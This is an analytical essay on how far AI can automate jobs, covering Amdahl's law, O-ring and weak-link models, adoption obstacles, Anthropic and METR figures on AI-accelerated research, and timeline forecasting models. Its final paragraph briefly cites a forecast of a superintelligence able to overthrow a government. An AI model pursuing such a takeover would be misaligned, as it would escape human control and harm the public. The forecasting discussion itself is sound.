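In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that general models would replace specialised ones. The first, that progress would slow as training became more expensive, has held up poorly. The second was that developers can't train on data they don't have. For example, one manufacturer wanted a system to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts. Lack of data is still an obstacle, though a current model might manage to compare a photograph with the firm's catalogue without retraining. If so, a project that cost millions would need only a few days of set-up.

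Falling costs weaken the conclusion further. In the invented example, dividing the cost of AI by 100 has the same effect on the best choice as multiplying the amount of work by 100. The firm that spends $100,000 a year would then move from partial to full automation. If the cost halved every year, it would fall that far in less than seven years. In this model, partial automation lasts only if the cost of accuracy stops falling relative to wages while people still do part of the work.

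Running a model at higher effort can still cost much more for a small gain in accuracy. For Claude Fable 5.2, each of the last three points on the Artificial Analysis index added $5.82 to the cost of a task. If each point meant one more usable result in a hundred attempts, the extra effort would save money only when a failure cost more than about $580 to redo. Users would choose lower effort for most tasks and have people deal with the failures. But each new model can shift the whole trade-off in AI's favour.

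A stronger reason to expect people to stay involved is the cost of errors. Suppose that a check finds every failure, and that without it each failure costs L, including the cost of redoing the work. Dropping the check saves v but turns a failure that costs W to redo into one that costs L. It is worth doing only if L is less than

W + v / (1 − p)

With W at $100 and v at $20, as in the first example, the limits are:

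| Success rate | Largest cost of a failure at which it pays to stop checking |
|---|---|
| 65% | $157 |
| 80% | $200 |
| 95% | $500 |
| 99% | $2,100 |
| 99.9% | $20,100 |

The analyst's firm could stop checking internal summaries, where a mistake costs perhaps $200, once AI gets 80 per cent of them right. It would have to keep checking reports on which a client will base a $10,000 decision until the success rate reached about 99.8 per cent. AI could improve for years and a person would still have to check those reports, unless checking became much cheaper.

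## Why can AI do many of a job's tasks and still leave much of the job to people?

Checking is one of several tasks that people may still have to do after AI takes over the rest of a job, and even a small amount of remaining work limits how much a firm gains. Suppose AI does half the work in a job, at no cost and without mistakes. If the other half takes as long as before, a person can produce at most twice as much.

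In the hypothetical example of the market research analyst, 30 of the 40 hours in a week are exposed to AI. If AI did all 30 hours of that work without taking any of the analyst's time, each study would still take the analyst 10 hours, so the analyst could finish four studies a week instead of one.

### The work that remains

If AI takes over a share s of the working time and the rest doesn't change, output per worker rises at most by a factor of

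1 / (1 − s)

If AI only makes that share of the work k times as fast, the factor is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time affected | Output if AI does it for nothing | Output if it becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (the 5 hours the analyst handed over) | 1.14 times | 1.13 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 75% (all the exposed hours) | 4 times | 3.1 times |
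| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Most of the increase in output from automating a job comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first half doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 90 to 95 per cent. As AI does more of the work, the remaining tasks fill more of a person's week. Once AI does 90 per cent, a task that used to take one hour in 40 takes one hour in four. Doing that task twice as fast would then raise output by 14 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent before.

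How many analysts the firm keeps depends on how many studies its clients want. If they want four times as many, it needs all its analysts, and if they want twice as many, it needs half of them. The formula also assumes that every study needs the same amount of each task. An analyst who brings three finished versions of a report to one meeting might avoid a second meeting, which would make the gain larger than the formula allows.

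### When one weak step spoils the product

In the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, doing more of one task can't make up for doing another badly. The value of the product is

V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value of a perfect product and each q is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. Ten steps at 0.99 give 90 per cent of the full value. If AI does one of them for nothing but at a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its value.

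Better work on some steps makes the others matter more. Suppose a perfect report is worth $10,000 and a person can raise the quality of one of its ten steps from 0.5 to 0.99. If the other nine steps have a quality of 0.9, this adds about $1,900 to the report's value. If AI has raised those nine to 0.99, it adds almost $4,500. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor concludes that automation raises the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain".

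Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest. In an invented example, a study has four tasks, and the quality of each is the hours the analyst spends on it divided by 20, up to 1. The analyst has 40 hours, and a perfect study is worth $10,000. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8 for $2,000 per task.

| Tasks automated | Analyst's hours on each remaining task | Value of the study | Value after paying for machines |
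|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $625 | $625 |
| One | 13.3 | $2,370 | $370 |
| Two | 20 | $6,400 | $2,400 |
| Three | 40 | $5,120 | −$880 |

A firm that considered one task at a time would buy no machine, although buying two together would almost quadruple what is left after costs. If the machines improved smoothly, the firm would automate nothing until their quality reached about 0.68, and then automate two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb's model also produces such jumps. They find that pay can rise under partial automation because the analyst's remaining work contributes more. Pay may not rise, however, if many analysts are competing for that work.

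Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when the quality of one task affects the value of the others, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their conclusion applies better to a report that one wrong figure can ruin than to a batch of separate translations. The link between tasks also stops protecting the analyst once machines can do all four tasks well and cheaply.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of tasks can cause similar jumps. Automating a step saves more time if AI can also do the steps next to it. Suppose three consecutive steps each take an hour by hand. A person needs 40 minutes to check AI's output, whether it covers one step or all three, and redoes whatever fails.

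| Chance that AI gets a step right | Minutes saved if a person checks every step | Minutes saved if a person checks only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −12 | −1 |
| 80% | 24 | 52 |
| 95% | 51 | 114 |

At 60 per cent, AI is useless for this work either way. At 95 per cent, it saves almost two of the three hours, but only if the steps run without interruption. So two analysts with equal exposure could gain very different amounts if one has to call the client between steps.

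### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to economic growth. They combine the output of all tasks into total output Y with the formula

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1, so every task is essential. If σ is ½ and there are two tasks, the formula becomes

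Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

With 2 units of each task, total output is 1. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of the first task, total output rises only to 2.

Jones and Tonetti used this framework to measure what automation contributed to growth in the United States. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had taken on no new tasks in the private business sector after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (roughly, growth that doesn't come from extra workers and equipment) would not have happened. Better machines on the same tasks would have added little, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth.

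Their forecasts depend heavily on which historical pattern AI follows. If it continues the pattern of the whole business sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this takes so long because growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. People still decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can do the inversion immediately.

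Jones and Tonetti's historical measurement is fragile because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they themselves call "heroic". Even their fast case is based on how quickly automation spread in the past, so the growth explosion would come sooner if AI learned new tasks faster than that. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

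*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), Epoch AI's reply, reports simulations with GATE, Epoch's forecasting model. In them, world output could grow by more than 20 per cent a year once AI had automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year required automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back much more.

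They don't deny that weak links exist. GATE uses a substitution parameter, ρ, of −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. But a moderately weak link is very different from a strict one. If AI supplies an unlimited amount of a share s of tasks, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining tasks, a formula like Jones and Tonetti's implies that output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1)

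If people can't move, the exponent is only 1/ρ. The table compares these cases with one in which tasks must stay in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks AI supplies without limit | Fixed proportions, people move | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.65, people can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 345 times | 35 times |

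This is much simpler than GATE, but it shows how a result like Epoch's can arise. The speed of automation matters as much as the strength of the bottlenecks, because a 2.5-fold gain means growth of about 20 per cent a year if it is spread over five years, but less than 4 per cent a year if it is spread over 25.

Epoch's reply assumes that automation is fast. The 30 per cent is the share of tasks that AI can do, whether or not firms have given them to AI. The simulations also involve investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". When they allowed for uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change tasks, growth was still 12 per cent once AI had automated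 40 per cent of tasks. But they left out the time firms take to adopt AI. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, also acknowledges that a single constant ρ is a crude summary of how people and AI depend on each other.

The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that weak links alone rule out very fast growth, but it is much weaker evidence about when such growth would happen. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), argues that slow growth would require some tasks to be easy to automate and others to need many orders of magnitude more resources. The review ranks this among the more compelling objections but still considers it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The gap between what AI can do in mathematics and in ordinary office work makes such large differences in difficulty more plausible, at least for now.

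### What the figures from AI companies measure

AI companies probably show what happens when few other obstacles remain, because they have the newest models, their staff know how to use them, and much of their work is code.

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers still largely decide what the code should do and whether to accept it, and the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure that work.

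In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work Claude led. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may favour Claude or misidentify who led a shared project.

The third figure, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, measures how fast the models themselves improved. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per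 cent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right and progress has doubled in speed, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors.

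A 45-fold increase in code and a twofold increase in progress can both be correct. If writing code had taken half of all research time and became 45 times as fast, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.96. Another possible explanation is that the extra code is worth less than the code engineers used to write by hand. Experiments also need computing power, which coding agents don't supply. According to IT之家's Chinese-language summary, *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), Anthropic concedes that more code isn't necessarily better code or better business, but has seen no sign of falling quality.

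People are a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the company's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people interact with. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

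If that pattern held, infinitely fast agents would shorten the sessions by only a fifth, whereas people who answered instantly would shorten them by four fifths. But waiting agents cost little, and someone who runs six at once will naturally keep most of them waiting. The 80 per cent is therefore better evidence that people's attention is scarce than that the company is wasting four fifths of its agents' potential.

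New work has also appeared. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. The median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. In an April survey, 20 per cent of respondents said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress rules out the strictest views of bottlenecks in research, since more research labour has already sped things up without running into a shortage of computing power. The same kind of formula shows how much this rules out. Suppose that research needs labour and computing power with equal weight, and that AI makes labour unlimited while computing power stays on its earlier path. Progress can then speed up by at most

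2^(−1/ρ)

times. That is 1.4 times if ρ is −2, twice if it is −1, and 2.9 times if it is −0.65. An actual doubling would exclude the first case but allow a ceiling not far above the present speed. If the true factor is 1.4, it excludes very little. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both judgements are based largely on tasks with clear answers.

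### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Most firms have changed far less than Anthropic. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US businesses that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools.

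Most of the companies that cut hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces half of them will have 40 per cent fewer people after ten years without laying anyone off.

Junior staff are likely to be affected first. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's account of its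 own workforce, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing.

Broader data fit a slowdown in hiring but don't establish its cause. Anthropic found no systematic rise in US unemployment among workers in highly exposed jobs since late 2022, and only suggestive evidence that firms hire fewer young people for those jobs. Neely cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs had fallen behind that of their peers. The researchers did not determine how much of this was due to AI.

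*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) found in interviews that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work. Some companies let one person own a whole workflow. Others moved people to tasks that AI couldn't do, such as reviewing code, judging sales prospects and making strategic decisions. Models of dependent tasks would predict both changes, since the first removes hand-overs and the second puts more time into the tasks that limit the overall result.

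The interviews can't show how common these patterns are, because the economists chose the companies for variety and all the companies were Anthropic customers. A manager who has just reorganised a department around AI also has an incentive to call the result valuable.

Surveys cover more firms in less detail. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it daily. The business and employee figures are compatible because a count of businesses gives small and large ones equal weight, and employees may use AI even if their employer hasn't adopted it. Neither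 survey measures how much work people have handed over to AI.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. Peck (2026) cites similar evidence in *AI's anti-change agents* from Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo, who found that profit margins and revenue per worker were flat in large US companies outside the biggest technology firms. But profits are a poor measure of how useful AI is. If every market research firm saves 20 per cent of its costs and competition forces all of them to cut prices, their clients get the benefit and the firms' profits stay the same.

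### Liability, licences and data

Some obstacles would remain even if AI could do the work perfectly. A rule that a licensed person must approve each result sets a minimum amount of human time. If a pharmacist used to spend five minutes on a refill and must still spend one minute approving it, AI can raise each pharmacist's output at most fivefold. A rule that accepts a two-second signature would do little to limit automation or protect the patient. How much licensing limits automation therefore depends on how much actual review the law requires, as well as on which occupations it covers.

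Liability can stop a project that would be worthwhile overall. Peck reports that banks worry about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Suppose a shopping agent is worth $50 a year to each customer and earns the bank $1 per customer, but one customer in a thousand gets an unwanted purchase that costs the bank $2,000. The bank expects to lose $1 per customer and won't offer the service, although customers would gain far more than the bank would lose. A higher fee, insurance or a different liability rule could solve this without any improvement in AI.

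Access to data limits AI in a similar way. However well an agent reasons, it can't analyse survey responses that a client's contract requires to stay in-house. In larger organisations, the information for one decision may also be spread across several systems and people. *The Orchestration Gap* (2026) argues that automation in complex industries stalls because firms lack software that routes work, tracks its state, blocks results that break the rules and stops where someone must give permission. This is a plausible explanation for why a capable model can go unused, but the paper offers a framework and a qualitative reading of a few industries, and doesn't measure how much such software would save.

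Clients and colleagues may want a person to be responsible for the work even where no law requires it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic attributes its staff's extra meetings partly to the importance of trust and accountability between people. The analyst's client may also want someone who can explain a wrong figure and bear the consequences. But that person needn't do all the work. If one analyst can take responsibility for four studies instead of one, the demand for accountability keeps the role in place without protecting the number of jobs.

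### Weak systems or slow organisations?

There is good evidence for the view that adoption is slow because AI systems are weak. In Epoch AI's tests in November, no model's work met the standard for an employee, so a firm that doesn't replace its staff with these models may be judging them correctly. Some companies in Anthropic's interviews also found tasks that AI didn't speed up.

Those who blame slow organisations can point to firms that have the tools but don't know what to do with them. At a dinner Peck attended, one executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of the value it had created. Experts at some of the companies Anthropic interviewed resisted AI, and Anthropic's filing lists "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth. McKinsey's 37 per cent figure also supports their view, because it stayed flat while the models improved a great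 deal.

Slow adoption can't explain much of the work that people still do at Anthropic, where staff want to use AI, face pressure to use it for everything and get new models first. Most of that work probably remains because the models can't do it well enough or because other tasks depend on human decisions. Most other companies can buy nearly the same models but hand over much less work to them. Part of that gap exists because their work is harder to check than code, but rules, data and habits probably account for a good deal of it too.

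Ability and organisation also affect each other. In the example of three consecutive steps, a firm is correct to refuse to reorganise while AI gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, though it would still appear in a survey as a slow adopter. If it still hasn't reorganised when AI reaches 95 per cent, it is wasting almost two hours on every three-hour piece of work.

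## How do forecasting models turn these factors into dates?

Forecasters try to estimate when AI will be able to do all cognitive labour. Their models start with inputs such as spending on chips, convert them into the share of tasks that AI can do, allow for AI speeding up its own development, and produce a date or a range of dates. Three influential models cover reasoning and computing power in some detail but contain much less about how people work with AI or how long firms take to change.

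### Davidson's model: a distance and a speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

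The main input is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run, it equals

efficiency of the algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute grows 5.2-fold in a year if the algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many calculations, and the developer spends twice as much.

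Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 per cent of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. How long it takes to close this gap depends on how fast effective compute grows.

A task counts as automated only if AI has been trained to do it and there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. By the middle estimate given earlier, the world's chips could supply the output of about 9 per cent of knowledge workers at the end of 2026. If AI could do 20 per cent of their tasks by then, there would be too few chips to automate them all. Davidson found that the chip requirement usually made little difference, because enough chips became available soon after AI could do a task.

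The result changed a good deal as Davidson added detail:

| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, with no help from AI | 8 |
| A fuller model of research and investment, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| The same model, with AI speeding up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 |

In the feedback in the third row, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. It also makes the economy richer, so developers can spend more on training. The median in the last row is lower partly because a large gap is impossible if full automation turns out to need little computing power. Some runs also assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years, and a tenth take more than 12.5.

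The model's median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043. The model has no separate input for training data and ignores the delay between developing a system and using it. Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, partly to allow for such delays. Davidson's own median stayed at three years, but the estimate given a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded rose to 20 years.

### GATE: chips for training or for work

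Epoch AI's *GATE* keeps effective compute but adds a choice about how to use it. Computing power can go into training, which lets AI do more kinds of task, or into inference, which supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. An imaginary planner makes this choice and decides how much of the world's output to invest, to get the most value from consumption over time.

The curve from effective compute to automated tasks has a simple form. Let T be the effective compute needed to train AI for every task, and let f₀ be the share of tasks automated at the start. Automation begins to rise when effective compute C reaches T divided by 10 to the power G. From there until C reaches T, the automated share is

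f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / G)

If, for example, f₀ = 4 per cent and G = 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 24 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. AI could then do 93 per cent of tasks with half the effective compute needed for full automation, so automating the last 7 per cent would require doubling effective compute.

A model can also do some tasks beyond the level of its training if it uses more computing power when it runs. In the simplest version, a task that needs ten times as much training as the largest model has had takes ten times as much computing power to run as it would on a sufficiently trained model. This works only up to a limit, beyond which no amount of computing power is enough. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount each worker needs, which rises steeply with the task's difficulty.

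GATE's adjustment costs make it expensive to add chips quickly. If x is the yearly rate of adding chips as a share of the existing stock, the cost compared with the ordinary price is

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding chips at a rate of half the stock a year costs about 1.6 times the ordinary price. At a rate equal to the whole stock, it costs 2.3 times as much. This could represent the queues for memory, packaging and chip factories, but it has nothing to do with a market research firm renegotiating its contracts.

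As AI automates more tasks, output rises and the planner can invest more in AI. According to Epoch AI's summary of *GATE*, effective compute in the model consistently reaches the level needed to automate most tasks within two decades. With the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20 per cent of world output in AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. Epoch describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and considers them more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers.

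GATE assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, so its results aren't evidence that AI will eventually do all intellectual work. If the analyst's client will only discuss a study's purpose with a person, GATE treats those four hours of discussion as a task that needs more effective compute. The assumption is reasonable for reasoning problems but much less so for work whose value depends on who does it.

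### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. In the one on general economics, an economist praised the model but objected to its use of a single constant for how people and AI depend on each other, because this relationship may change as AI improves. A system that does routine work for an experienced analyst today might later supervise the analyst, and new kinds of work might appear that only people can do at first. The reviewer thought that allowing for such changes could significantly alter the model's predictions.

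The same reviewer asked why larger models should need less computing power for difficult tasks when they usually cost more per token. A more capable model can need fewer tokens, so Claude Fable 5.2 can cost less per task than Opus 5.5 even though each token costs more. But this is one comparison, and prices include profit as well as computing costs.

Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE from the perspective of AI safety research, thought progress in the model was too slow and that its "fatal" assumptions effectively ignored AI that is faster or better than people. Such AI might do research that people couldn't, or find quicker ways to build chip factories. GATE also has no separate category for the computing power companies use for experiments, which Greenblatt believed was more than they use for training or for useful inference. Greenblatt wasn't sure that including inference compute made any difference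 to the results.

The economist's objection applies while people and AI share the work, and Greenblatt's applies mostly once AI does better research than people. Assuming a fixed relationship between people and AI is therefore probably the more serious weakness when forecasting how much of an analyst's job AI will take over in the next few years, while leaving out superhuman research probably matters more when forecasting the date of full automation.

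### The AI Futures model: from a trend to an automated coder

The third model comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. The model begins with a measured trend, and its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. It assumes the company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run such coders.

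In the December 2025 version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, then extends METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. The model links the horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in chips or researchers delays the date, and help from AI brings it forward.

Nobody knows how long the required horizon is. It is also unclear whether each doubling should take as much progress as the last. A system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so many forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. A simplified example shows how much this speed-up matters. It starts from a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

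| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months |
| 100 working years | 44 months | 26 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

After the automated coder, the model tracks AI's "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. Once AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, it can do all AI research. The model then simulates how quickly AI improves itself. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, but new ideas become harder to find and computing power for experiments stays limited. The final milestones include AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though the model converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

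Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, added two other ways to date the automated coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u now and has to reach U, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is

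d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the present uplift could be as low as 1.04, in which case the same calculation gives spring 2030.

All three methods produced similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

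### Where the limits appear in each model

The models divide the problem differently, and some limits have no place in any of them.

| | Davidson's model | GATE | AI Futures model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning capability** | Effective compute in the largest training run | The same, plus gains from using more computing power at each run | Coding ability, from time horizons, uplift or revenue; research taste separately |
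| **Inference cost** | AI needs enough chips to replace everyone who does a task | Rises with difficulty; inference competes with training for chips | Automated coders can use 5% of a company's computing power; other work isn't included |
| **Interaction with people** | Tasks that people still do limit progress; no cost of instructing or checking AI | People and AI depend on each other to a fixed degree; no cost of instructing or checking AI | People and AI jointly supply coding labour; no separate checking cost |
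| **Slow adoption** | Not in the simulation; Davidson allows for it by judgement | Not included, though users can assume that workers can't change tasks | Not included beyond AI companies |

The first two models assume that a digital worker's output is as ready to use as a person's, but checking it can take up most of the time that handing over a task requires. Coding uplift accounts for this better, because the time engineers spend instructing AI and correcting its work reduces the speed-up they get. But it covers one occupation at a few companies, where programs can test much of the output. An analyst whose figures need tracing to their sources may gain much less from the same system.

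Revenue is the only starting point here that reflects what customers buy, so slow adoption would show up in it. But the AI Futures model uses revenue to estimate how capable AI is, rather than how much work firms have handed over to it. A company's revenue can also rise because it moves chips from training to inference or earns a larger profit on each token.

### Extending a trend or modelling tasks

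Some forecasting models extend a trend in measured benchmark results, while others start from an estimate of what AI would need to do each task. The two approaches can give the same date today but respond very differently to a change in the world.

Suppose AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute to reach a given ability, and that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and the wait is a little over three years. If computing power stops growing, perhaps for lack of electricity, the wait doubles to more than six years. A forecast that only extends past progress over time would still give three years, because it doesn't include the cause of the growth. The AI Futures model avoids this problem by using effective compute, so it combines a trend with a model of what produces the trend.

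A trend can also hide how uncertain its latest point is. The upper end of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twelve times the lower end, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that the fitting method can even produce a shorter horizon for a model that has become better at some tasks.

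The larger problem is that METR's tasks don't test whether a system can work out what a client wants, so the forecaster has to add a step to get from technical work to other intellectual work. In the AI Futures model, that step is a rough conversion from research ability to general ability.

Task models cover the other work from the start, but they rely on quantities that nobody has observed. Davidson and Epoch based their training requirements on comparisons with the human brain. If such an estimate is 100 times too high, the forecast date is four years too late at Davidson's average pace of a tenfold increase every two years. The models also use a smooth curve to relate computing power to the share of tasks AI can do, which is more precise about the last few per cent of tasks than anyone's knowledge justifies. *GATE* acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute combines improvements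 that reduce the computing power needed for existing abilities with discoveries that make new abilities possible.

A recent trend is probably the better guide to coding and AI research over the next year or two, since it depends less on guesses about the distant end of the curve. It is a poor guide to when AI will do the rest of an analyst's job. The task models include that work, but their dates for it depend largely on the requirement they assume. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, newer data on computing power and algorithms have moved the dates from Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median inputs give 2034.

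### Why current forecasts still disagree

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

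Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. A doubling in speed, where a factor of 1.2 was expected without AI's help, implies that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, the chance of so large a contribution by November was less than 4 per cent.

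Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate. Those runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement on roughly the next year and a half is worth taking seriously, but the February date comes from a small and unusual subset of the model's original runs. The model gave a low probability to what happened, so its equations may be wrong as well as its inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

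The estimate itself could also be too high. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times and AI were still responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, no more than Lifland and colleagues use for May in one of their calculations.

Paul Christiano is less confident than they are but also considers very fast progress a serious possibility. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance that, unless development slows, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel's own date for superintelligence is 2030.

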